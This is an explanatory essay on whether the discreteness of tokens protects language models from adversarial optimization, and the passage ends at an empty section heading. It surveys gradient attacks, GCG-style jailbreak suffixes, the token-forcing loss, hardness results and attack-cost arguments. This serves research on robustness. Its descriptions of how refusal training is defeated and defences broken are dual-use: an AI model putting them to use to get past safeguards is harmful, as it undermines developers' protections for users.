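# Does the discreteness of language protect models against adversarial optimization?

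## Tokens, gradients and the argument from discreteness

An adversarial input is an input chosen by search to make a machine-learning model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. Researchers first studied such inputs in image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", reported that a change too small for a person to notice could arbitrarily alter a classifier's answer.

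Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are neural networks too. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, and an attacker who wants those requests answered might hope to repeat on text what works on pictures. This is harder because text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a similarly small change to a word. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) both still start from discreteness as what sets text apart from images. The dispute is over whether discreteness protects language models or only makes attacks more difficult, and less so as search methods improve.

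### From text to numbers

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and it comes from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A chatbot writes its reply by picking a token, adding it to the sequence and running the model again.

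Neural networks calculate with real numbers, so each token needs a numerical form. The simplest is a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a one at the chosen token's position and zeros everywhere else. The model also has an embedding matrix with one row per token. *Faster-GCG* (2024) writes the vocabulary as $\mathcal{V}$, the matrix as $W_E$ and its number of columns as $d$. Multiplying a one-hot vector by this matrix selects the token's row, called its embedding, which the model uses to represent the token internally. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) explains that this lookup is the first layer of most large language models. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 50,257 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, according to the online essay *Mapping the semantic void II*.

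After the embedding lookup, the model computes its output probabilities by ordinary arithmetic on real numbers, so the only discrete part on the input side is the tokens themselves.

### One step on an image

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from some desired output. A gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Backpropagation, a standard procedure, computes the whole gradient with roughly as much computation as a few runs of the model. Gradient descent then moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Developers train networks this way by adjusting the weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

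Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how little work this takes with pictures. Their fast gradient sign method replaces an image $x$ by

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, and $J$ for the training loss, which the attacker wants to raise. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the pixels is $\nabla_x J$. The method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it, the gradient determines whether each pixel's value should go up or down, and then all the pixels change at once by the same amount $\epsilon$.

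In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, $\epsilon$ is 0.007, which matches the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image file can store. They also tested larger steps on whole test sets. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong, though people could still read the digits. On small colour photographs, with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, a convolutional network (the usual design for images at the time) got 87.15% wrong.

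Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such small changes can have a large effect because an attacker can make very many of them at once. Suppose part of the network multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight, of average size $m$, and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01, moving one value by 0.007 shifts the total by 0.00007 on average, and moving all of them shifts it by more than 10.

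Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that in convolutional networks with random weights, a single gradient step reverses a yes-or-no answer with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the length of that step relative to the input vector's length shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number $d$ of input values grows. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, and trained networks may behave differently from random ones, but the result fits what attackers see in practice.

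When one step is not enough, the attacker takes several. Projected gradient descent repeats a smaller step of size $\alpha$ and, after each one, pulls the image back into the permitted region around the original:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The region $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$ contains every image whose pixels all lie within $\epsilon$ of the original's, and $\Pi$ maps an image to the nearest point in that region. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that this attack is still the standard test of a defence for image models.

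### The same step on a token

An attacker who holds a language model's weights can compute a gradient with respect to a token's embedding and take a step, but the step will almost certainly end at a point that matches no token. GPT-J's embedding space has 4,096 dimensions and only 50,257 tokens, 95% of which lie within 0.1 of a sphere of radius 1 centered on their average. The model can still compute with points that match no token. *Mapping the semantic void*, an earlier essay in the same series, fed GPT-J such points, asked for definitions, and got them. But someone using a chatbot sends text, and no text has such a point as its embedding.

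An attacker can turn an optimized embedding back into text by rounding it to the nearest token, but this tends to fail in one of two ways. If the embedding has moved only a short distance, the nearest token is still the one the attacker started from. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, shifted the embeddings of a prompt far enough to change the model's behaviour, but rounding still returned the original prompt word for word. If the embedding has moved further, rounding can produce a different token that lacks the effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimized an embedding that kept reasoning models from finishing their answers. When they replaced it with the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before optimization. The distance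 to the nearest token was often larger than the error the attack could tolerate.

This loss of attack strength when converting back to actual tokens is the rounding gap. Some methods round after every small step instead of once at the end, and recompute the gradient at the new token. *CodeCipher* (2024), a technique for disguising source code from language models, does this. Zhang and colleagues also tried repeated rounding, but it did not fully close the gap for their attack.

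Pixels are discrete too, since an 8-bit pixel value has only 256 levels. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) therefore called pixels only "(near) continuous" in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. But these levels are ordered and evenly spaced, so rounding changes a pixel value by at most half a level. Tokens have no such order, and their neighbours in embedding space are far away. If anything about text protects a model, it is this wide spacing more than discreteness itself.

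The gradient is still useful when the inputs are discrete tokens. Write $g$ for the gradient with respect to the embedding at one position, and $e_u$ and $e_v$ for the embeddings of the current token $u$ and a candidate $v$. The predicted change in the loss from swapping $u$ for $v$ is the dot product $\langle g, e_v - e_u \rangle$, so one gradient computation gives a prediction for every token in the vocabulary. But these predictions are only reliable for small changes in the embedding, and a token swap is a large change. Greedy coordinate gradient, the best-known attack on language models, therefore uses them only to shortlist candidates, which it checks by running the model.

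### What the attacker minimizes, and with what access

Most search-based attacks on text append a short string of tokens, a suffix, to a prompt and try to make the model begin its reply in a particular way. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write attack algorithms, gives the usual objective, the token-forcing loss. With $C(\mathbf{x})$ for the model's full input, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(t_i \mid C(\mathbf{x}) \oplus t_{<i}\right).$$

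The attacker may change only the suffix $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$, which consists of $L$ tokens from the vocabulary. The target $\mathbf{t} = (t_1, \dots, t_T)$ is the sequence of $T$ tokens that the attacker wants the model to produce. $C(\mathbf{x})$ contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the suffix, in the format the model expects. The symbol $\oplus$ joins two sequences end to end, and $t_{<i}$ is the part of the target before position $i$. The term $p_\theta(t_i \mid \dots)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the $i$-th target token after everything that precedes it.

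Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of the whole target. It is zero when the model is certain to produce the target and grows as the target becomes less likely. If the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of one half, the loss is $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.9$ and the target appears about once in a thousand tries. A model that gave equal probability to every token in GPT-J's vocabulary would have a loss of about 108 for the same target.

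Attackers lower the loss in order to elicit unwanted behaviour. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) targeted the opening of a compliant reply because they expected a model that had begun to comply to continue. They reported the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted cases in which the attack produces the unwanted behaviour. Success rates are comparable only if they use the same criterion for success, and the criterion varied even within this paper. One test required the model to output an exact string, while another required a reasonable attempt at a forbidden task, which sometimes took human judgment to assess.

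They also need to assume the same attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For search over text, the main division is between white-box access to the model's weights, which is needed to compute gradients, and black-box access to its outputs only. An attacker can still optimize a suffix on an open model and then try it on a closed one, which Zou and colleagues did with some success. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) added a gray-box setting, in which the model's weights and important parts of the defence stay secret.

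### Less room and a harder search

Automatic attacks on text did badly before 2023, and Zou and colleagues gave two reasons. Discrete inputs leave the attacker far fewer effective dimensions to work in, and they seem to make the search computationally difficult.

A 20-token suffix, the length Zou and colleagues used, allows about $10^{94}$ different strings with GPT-J's vocabulary, or about 312 bits of choice. Changing each pixel value in the 224-by-224 image by at most one level up or down is invisible, yet it allows about 239,000 bits of choice. The attacker on text has far less room, but $10^{94}$ is still an enormous number, and counting strings doesn't show whether any of them does what the attacker wants.

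The search is hard because there is no reliable gradient to follow. With 20 positions and 50,256 alternatives at each, there are about a million possible single-token swaps, and finding the exact effect of each one requires running the model. There are about 480 billion possible pairs of swaps.

These effects are distinct and can work against each other. A single-token suffix gives an attacker so few options that they can try them all. A longer suffix allows more options, but the attacker can't search them as thoroughly. Jain and colleagues pointed out that in continuous problems, enlarging the permitted region requires no extra computation from the attacker, whereas adding tokens may not help an attacker who can evaluate only a fixed number of strings.

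The distinction also matters for interpreting a failed attack. The failure rate alone doesn't show whether the model is truly robust or the attack is too weak to find adversarial inputs that exist. Carlini and colleagues described both possibilities after their own attempts with the text attacks of early 2023 mostly failed.

Later the same year, Jain and colleagues looked back at how attacks had developed and called discreteness "only a temporary roadblock". By then, optimizers that combined gradients with random search had produced working attacks on chatbots, some of which transferred to commercial systems. But when Jain and colleagues tested simple defences, they found that adaptive attacks, those designed or tuned for the particular defence under test, were harder than in computer vision. They attributed this to text optimizers being weak and needing a lot of computation. In vision, they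 wrote, one to five gradient computations are enough for an attack. The text attack they studied used 513,000 model evaluations, and they put the general gap at five to six orders of magnitude. They also tried to optimize attacks that would break the model and get past a perplexity filter (a check for improbable text), but the optimizer could not do both.

The two judgments are compatible because one concerns whether an attacker can break an undefended model at all, and the other concerns whether the same attacker can also satisfy a further constraint. In 2023, Jain and colleagues did not predict whether text optimizers would improve rapidly, but they said that if they did, the security of language models would come to look more like that of computer vision. By 2026, *Claudini* had more than thirty published optimizers to use as baselines.

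### Four premises

The claim that discreteness protects language models is really several claims, and people who defend it or attack it often have only one of them in mind. Spelled out, the argument needs these premises:

1. Token inputs leave too little room for adversarial inputs to exist.
2. Where adversarial inputs do exist, finding them is costly.
3. The cost will stay high as methods and attackers improve.
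4. The attacker has no cheaper way in.

Premise 1 is about the loss of room, and premise 2 is about the harder search. Premise 3 is about a trend, so measurements made with a single year's optimizers cannot establish it. Jain and colleagues' remark about the roadblock is relevant to premise 3, while their results on adaptive attacks are mainly relevant to premise 2. Premise 4 is about the alternatives to searching over tokens with gradients. For example, an attacker might send an image to a model that accepts images, have another language model write persuasive requests, or retrain an open model until it no longer refuses.

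If premise 1 held without exception, premises 2 and 3 would be unnecessary, because there would be no adversarial text for a search to find. Premise 4 would still be needed, because an attacker could send an image or retrain an open model instead. If premise 1 holds only for some models and behaviours, protection in the remaining cases requires premises 2, 3 and 4 all to hold.

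## What would count as real protection

An attack on a model can fail for at least four reasons, and people call all of them protection.

### Four reasons an attack can fail

The simplest reason an attack can fail is that no adversarial input exists. Suppose a spam filter reads ten-word messages and the attacker may replace each word with one particular synonym. Each message then has 1,024 versions, and the defender can run the filter on all of them. If the verdict is the same for every version of a message, this attacker can't change it, whatever computers or methods they have.

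An adversarial input may also exist but be infeasible for any realistic attacker to find. For example, a digital signature is a short string of bits that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message and that anyone can verify. If a signature has 512 bits, some 512-bit string would make a forged message pass, and a computer can check any candidate almost instantly. But nobody knows a feasible way to find such a string without the key. Even cryptographic assumptions can weaken. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography now in use, though not in the newer post-quantum standards.

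A defence offers weaker protection if it only makes the search for an attack take a lot of computation with today's methods. In 2023, Jain and colleagues pointed to a 2022 image defence that cleans each picture before classifying it. Nobody had broken it yet, but two analyses suggested that it was insecure and that attacking it just took too much computation. A better search method or cheaper hardware can end this kind of protection.

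The last reason is gradient masking, where a defence appears to succeed because it hides useful gradients, even though adversarial inputs remain. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before classification. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack gets no direction and stays where it started. An attacker can still find adversarial images by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, or by searching without gradients. Thermometer encoding, an image defence that turned pixel values into discrete codes, failed this way.

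The attack success rate can be zero in all four cases, so a defender has to look at what happens when the attacker uses more computation or changes method. More computation gradually weakens a defence that only makes adversarial inputs slow to find, and a change of method can defeat gradient masking at once. Neither helps the attacker if no adversarial input exists, and only a mathematical breakthrough helps against a sound signature scheme.

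Premise 1 of the argument from discreteness is the claim that adversarial inputs do not exist. Premises 2 and 3 together amount to the claim that searching for such inputs is infeasible, or at least will remain computationally demanding. A sceptic would reply that discreteness is a natural form of gradient masking, because it deprives the attacker of a reliable gradient without removing the adversarial inputs.

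### A hard problem with easy cases

The best theoretical support for premise 2 comes from Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. They studied programs that sort text into categories, such as spam and non-spam. Their attacker has a document of $n$ words, a list of permitted replacements for each word, and permission to change at most $m$ words. The goal is to maximize $C_y$, the classifier's score for a wrong label $y$:

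$$\mathbf{l}^* = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{l}\|_0 \le m} C_y\left(V(T_{\mathbf{l}}(\mathbf{x}))\right).$$

The vector $\mathbf{l}$ records which replacement the attacker picks at each position, with a zero for each word left alone, and $\|\mathbf{l}\|_0$ counts the changed words. $T_{\mathbf{l}}(\mathbf{x})$ is the altered document, and $V$ turns it into embeddings.

Lei and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

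The proof turns an NP-hard problem, subset sum, into an attack on text. Subset sum asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up exactly to a target. In the attack, each word's embedding contains one of the numbers, its replacement contributes zero, and the attacker minimizes the squared distance between the total and the target. If five words carry the numbers 3, 9, 14, 20 and 27, and the target is 43, the only exact solution is to keep the words carrying 9, 14 and 20 and replace the other two. Five words allow 32 combinations, which are easy to search, but a hundred allow about $10^{30}$.

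Squared distance is convex, meaning roughly that its graph is shaped like a bowl, so gradient descent can minimize it without getting stuck. The problem is hard only because the attacker must keep or replace whole words. If the attacker could keep a fraction of each word, keeping 43/73 of every word (about 59%) would hit the target of 43. In a small example of the rounding gap, rounding those fractions to the nearest whole number keeps all five words, and the total of 73 overshoots the target by 30.

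So discreteness can turn an easy problem into an NP-hard one. But the same paper also describes conditions under which a simple attack comes close to the best possible. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set $S$. The function $f$ is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that changing a word never adds more after other changes than it would have added before them. Formally, for any sets $X \subseteq Y$ and any word $w$ outside $Y$,

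$$f(X \cup \{w\}) - f(X) \ge f(Y \cup \{w\}) - f(Y).$$

A greedy attacker repeatedly changes whichever word raises the score most, until $m$ words have changed. If $f$ is submodular, this achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with $m$ words. At any step, making all $m$ changes from the best solution would close the gap between the current score and the best possible one. Because returns diminish, the gains from making each of those changes alone must sum to at least the whole gap. At least one of them therefore closes at least $1/m$ of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $m$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original, which is always less than $1/e$.

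A small example is a classifier with two filters, each of which responds to certain words. The classifier adds together each filter's strongest response in the text. All responses start at zero, each word has one permitted replacement, and the attacker may change two words.

| Word changed | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Gain if changed first | Gain after changing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 8 | – |
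| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The greedy attacker changes A first and then B or C, for a score of 10. The best choice is to change B and C, which scores 12, so greedy search reaches 83% of the maximum score.

Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified kinds of network, and chatbots don't meet the conditions for either. The first is a convolutional network that processes non-overlapping windows of words and gives no filter a negative weight in the final score. The proof for this network also requires that the attacker use only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time. It stores only one number as its memory, and it has positive weights and an activation function that rises more and more slowly as its input grows.

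The convolutional theorem also requires that each word have only one possible replacement, which the paper doesn't state. Suppose word A has two possible replacements, one that switches on filters 1 to 4 and another that switches on filters 5 to 7. Changing word B switches on filters 1 and 2, and changing word C switches on filters 3 and 4. If each active filter adds one point, allowing B to change raises the best score from 4 to 5 when only A could change before, but from 5 to 7 when both A and C could. B adds more when more words can already change, so $f$ isn't submodular.

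Greedy search often works without the guarantee. In 2019, Lei and colleagues attacked a convolutional network on three tasks, changing up to 20% of the words. Ordinary greedy search succeeded in 25% to 45% of cases. A version that used gradients to choose as many as five words at a time, then tried combinations of replacements, succeeded in 45% to 56%. They also attacked a recurrent network with 512 hidden units, although the theorem covers only networks with one. Changing words and paraphrasing whole sentences cut that network's accuracy at detecting fake news from 93.3% to 16.5%.

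In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues cited the NP-hardness result and then attacked classifiers by greedily changing single characters. Against a news classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model, the attack succeeded in 98.5% of cases. On average, it took fewer than four character changes and about nine seconds per text.

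None of this contradicts the theorem, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance, but most of the instances an attacker meets may still be easy. Subset sum, for example, is easy when the numbers are small. If each of a hundred words has a whole-number value up to 1,000, no total exceeds 100,000, and a program can list every reachable total in about ten million steps. The theorem also concerns finding the best possible set of replacements, while an attacker needs only a set that changes the verdict.

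For the same reason, cryptography can't rely on worst-case hardness. Users pick their keys at random, so if half of all keys were easy to break, half of all users would be exposed. Cryptographers need average-case hardness, meaning a way to generate random problems so that every efficient attacker fails on nearly all of them. Language model developers have no comparable procedure. Training selects weights that predict text and follow instructions, and nothing in it makes the attacker's search problem hard.

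### Robustness against limited attackers

A classifier's security could in principle be based on cryptography. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classifier for which adversarial inputs exist, but which resists every polynomial-time attacker under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The construction starts with any classifier that small changes can fool. Whoever supplies the inputs creates a fresh pair of keys for each one, signs the input with the secret key, and attaches the signature and the public key. The new classifier checks the signature first. It reports tampering if the check fails and otherwise passes the input to the old classifier.

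An attacker who alters the input now has to either forge a signature or substitute a public key whose matching secret key the attacker knows. To block the substitution, Garg and colleagues store the public key in an error-correcting code, which adds so much redundancy that the attacker would have to change a large part of the input to replace the key. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still forge the signature by trying every possible string, and because signatures are short, the total change remains small. Garg and colleagues also built a version that always gives an answer instead of reporting tampering, but it works only for an artificial task in which the correct label depends on whether the signature is valid.

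This construction needs several things that natural language lacks, starting with a trusted signer. A chatbot's user writes the whole message and may be the attacker, so a signature would establish who wrote it but not whether the model should comply. A developer could sign its own instructions, but the model would still have to read unsigned text from everyone else. The proof also limits how far the attacker may move from an original input, but someone writing a prompt has no original. Finally, ordinary language has no code that makes small changes detectable, and many different sentences express the same request. Garg and colleagues left open whether natural tasks, such as image classification, could have this kind of robustness.

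They also proved a converse. If a classifier is noticeably safer against polynomial-time attackers than against unlimited ones, and a computer can efficiently generate its inputs and measure the distances between them, then NP must contain problems that are hard on average. An unconditional proof of such robustness would therefore prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

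A result from the year before points the other way and applies directly to discrete inputs. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) studied inputs made of $n$ independently random parts, such as strings of bits. If a classifier makes errors on a constant fraction of these inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can turn nearly any input into a misclassified one by changing about $\sqrt{n}$ parts. For an input of 10,000 bits, that is on the order of 100 changes. The attacker needs no access to the classifier's internals.

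The attack goes through the input from left to right. At each position, it uses random sampling to estimate how likely an error would be if the rest of the input were filled in at random. It changes the current part if the change would raise this probability enough, or if keeping the part would lower it too much.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, extended the result to classifiers with much lower error rates. If the initial error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the attacker accepts a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of changes is at most proportional to $\sqrt{n \ln(1/\varepsilon\delta)}$. They also covered sequences in which each part depends on earlier ones, as words do. But in that version the attacker intervenes while the sequence is being generated, and later parts adapt to the changes, rather than editing a finished text. They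 also noted that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for particular kinds of data.

Bit strings are as discrete as text, so these theorems show that discreteness alone doesn't make the search infeasible. Etesami and colleagues also showed that a method can need exponentially many queries if it chooses them all in advance or tests only inputs close to the original. Their algorithm takes polynomial time because it also tests inputs far from the original and uses the results to choose its next step. An exponential query count for one family of methods is therefore weak evidence for premise 3.

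### Whether the attacker's budget should count

A defender who hasn't proved that attacks are infeasible can still point out that they cost money. Researchers disagree about how much credit a defence should get for this.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give a defence little credit for merely increasing the computation an attack needs. They assume that the attacker has a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much work it takes to break. On that basis they tested twelve published defences and broke most of them in over 90% of cases. They accept that a defence may rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but they don't consider it secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) can break it in 24 hours.

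Cryptographers commonly aim for attacks to require at least $2^{128}$ operations. The text attack that Jain and colleagues studied used 513,000 model evaluations, or about $2^{19}$. At a trillion operations per evaluation, roughly what a model with seven billion weights needs to read 70 tokens, that is about $2^{59}$ operations. An attack requiring $2^{128}$ operations would take several hundred billion billion times as much work.

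Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the threat model, which states what an attacker can do, should limit the number of model evaluations. Research on images usually limits how much the attacker may change a picture, since a person might notice. They argued that this kind of limit makes little sense for chatbots because nobody checks the inputs by eye and the maximum prompt length is too large to constrain an attacker. Under their proposal, a defence that greatly increases the number of evaluations an attack needs has value even if an attacker who can run more of them could break it.

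Which standard is better depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Suppose one search costs \$20 and succeeds one time in ten, so a success costs \$200 on average. Someone who wants a single answer worth \$10,000 will pay that. Lowering the attack success rate from 10% to 1% raises the price to \$2,000, which is still worth paying. When one success can do serious harm, Nasr and colleagues' standard is the right one, because expense only delays a determined attacker.

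Suppose a fraudster wants to manipulate 100,000 automated assistants and expects to gain \$5 from each. If every assistant requires its own \$200 search, the attack costs \$20 million and brings in \$500,000. The defence makes the fraud unprofitable even though each single attack remains feasible, and Jain and colleagues' measure captures this benefit. But if one adversarial input works on all the assistants, the fraudster pays \$200 only once. Reuse is a realistic concern because Zou and colleagues' suffixes transferred to other models. A budget therefore has to be stated per success, taking reuse into account.

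A measured cost of attack also needs a date, because it applies only to the methods and hardware of its time. If the cost of a search halved every year, the fraudster's \$20 million bill would fall below \$500,000 in six years, and the fraud would become profitable. Jain and colleagues asked whether anyone could prove a minimum cost for attacking a given defence. Such a minimum would still hold if search methods improved.

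## Whether adversarial texts exist and how much control they give

According to premise 1, token inputs leave too little room for adversarial inputs to exist. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix gives an attacker about 312 bits of choice, or 15.6 per token. An attacker who can set every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image has about 1.2 million bits, nearly 4,000 times as many.

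Whether 312 bits is too few depends on what the attacker wants the model to write. If the model always picks its most probable token, each prompt leads to exactly one reply. With a vocabulary of size $V$, there are $V^{20}$ 20-token suffixes but $V^{21}$ possible 21-token replies, so the suffixes can reach at most one such reply in 50,000, however good the search is. Premise 1 is therefore true for long random targets.

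But attackers rarely want random text. Suppose the model would produce the target with probability $q$ without an attack, and different suffixes act like independent draws from its possible replies. About one suffix in $1/q$ would then work, so the attacker needs $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of choice in the suffix. A target of ten random tokens needs about 156 bits, while a target of ten tokens that each have a probability of one half needs only 10. Real models don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the number of input bits an attacker needs for each output bit has to be measured.

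### The price of an output bit

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a model's input an attacker must control to determine a given amount of its output. He started with an attacker who can change the model's activations, the vectors it computes with, instead of its tokens. The attacker adds a perturbation to the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens to try to make the model continue with $t$ particular tokens.

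Each embedding consists of $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, so the attacker controls $adp$ bits. The target is one of $V^t$ sequences, so it takes $t \log_2 V$ bits to specify. Fort assumed that fixing one output bit always takes the same number of input bits, $\chi$, which he called the attack resistance. The longest target the attacker can force, $t_{\max}$, then satisfies

$$a\,d\,p = \chi\, t_{\max} \log_2 V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_{\max} = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}\,a = \kappa a.$$

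The number of output tokens an attacker can control should grow linearly with the number of attacked tokens, with a slope of $\kappa$ output tokens per attacked token.

To test this, Fort drew random contexts and targets and optimized the perturbation by gradient descent. He defined $t_{\max}$ as the target length at which half the attacks succeed. He also let the attacker use only a fraction $f$ of each embedding's dimensions, or required one perturbation to force $n$ different targets in $n$ different contexts. The same reasoning predicts $t_{\max} = \kappa f a / n$, and the results for twelve combinations he tried on a model with 1.4 billion weights fell close to that line.

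The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, has embeddings of 512 dimensions at 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Controlling one token's activations let Fort dictate about 24.2 output tokens, or 378 bits. Dividing 8,192 by 378 gives a resistance of 21.7. Resistance stayed between 15 and 25 across five Pythia models, the largest 40 times the size of the smallest. Three models from outside the family had higher resistances of 26.8, 28.9 and 49.0, so resistance isn't the same for all models.

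Fort then attacked the 70-million-weight model by changing its input tokens. He took a random 40-token context and replaced its first tokens one position at a time, trying the entire vocabulary at each position and keeping the best token. Forcing one random output token took about 11.7 input tokens, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4. On average, the attack needed roughly 8 input tokens per output token.

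| Attack on the 70-million-weight model | Activations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the attacker sets per attacked token | 8,192 | 15.6 |
| Output tokens controlled per attacked token | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Input bits per output bit | 21.7 | 8.3 |

Per token, the attack on activations is about 200 times as strong as the attack on text. But it sets 525 times as many bits, so the two attacks differ in strength per bit by a factor of only 2.6. Fort's explanation is that an attacker's power depends mainly on how many dimensions they control compared with how many they want to determine. On this view, text is hard to attack more because a token carries few bits than because text can't be changed in small steps. Fort attributes the remaining difference to training, since the model has only learned to respond to tokens.

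The two resistances match less closely than they appear to, because the bit count for activations depends on the number format. Storing the same numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 would double the measured resistance without changing the model's behaviour. If only about 6 of the 16 bits had any effect, the two resistances would be equal.

Fort concluded that tokenization is in some sense "a very powerful defense" because it shrinks the space the attacker can search. At 8.3 input bits per output bit, a 20-token suffix gives the attacker about 38 bits of control, enough to force only two or three random tokens. If the same ratio holds for text that the model might produce anyway, 38 bits is also enough for any target that the model would produce once in 200 billion tries, and an opening with a probability of one in a million would need only about 11 tokens. Tokenization therefore protects much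 less against an attacker who wants a reply to which the model already gives a small probability than against one who wants arbitrary text.

The 8-token figure is weak evidence about chatbots, though. Fort tried token substitution on one very small model that had no training in refusing requests, with random targets of at most four tokens. Refusal training might increase the number of tokens needed to produce the particular replies that attackers want. The search also never revised a token once it had chosen one, so a better search might need fewer than 8 tokens.

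### Larger models and likelier targets

In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues ran a similar test on models with 7 to 40 billion weights. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia excerpt of 8 to 32 tokens, would make a chosen token the most probable continuation. When they drew the target evenly from the whole range of likely and unlikely tokens, they succeeded in 46% of cases on Falcon-7b. This is surprisingly close to Fort's result on a model one hundredth the size, where he needed 11.7 tokens to succeed half the time.

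Likelier targets were easier to reach. Bhargava and colleagues could force the model to output any of its 75 most probable next tokens at least 85% of the time, and the token that actually came next in Wikipedia over 97% of the time. But some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four or fewer added tokens, and among the targets they reached, a token's initial rank hardly predicted how long the prompt had to be. A failed search doesn't prove that a target is unreachable, because the search may have missed a prompt that works.

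*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner test of whether a text's improbability determines how much control is needed to produce it. They optimized a single input vector until a model reproduced a given text from it. On Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose but only 792 tokens of random words. But measured in bits of improbability removed, the capacity was nearly the same, at about 4,870 for old books, 4,770 for recent fan fiction and 4,540 for random words. Capacity also grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts.

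In the same data, the newer model needs fewer input bits per output bit. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but Kuratov and colleagues got 139 tokens of random words out of the first and 316 out of the second, or about 15 and 6 input bits per output bit. They suspected that better training lets a model make fuller use of its input vectors. If so, it also gives an attacker who can set those vectors more control over the output.

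Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model got 99% of the tokens right when shown the correct preceding text at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found this criterion too generous, because when the model has to continue from its own output, one early mistake derails the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for 1,568 tokens passed the original test with 99.96% accuracy but averaged only 40% when the model continued from its own output.

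Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened the target one token at a time, requiring perfect reproduction at each stage, and still reached 1,438 tokens on average. Restricting the search to fewer dimensions raised the figure for another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, from 335 tokens to 957, so the lower figure largely reflected the optimizer's limits rather than the model's.

### A prompt that needs no search

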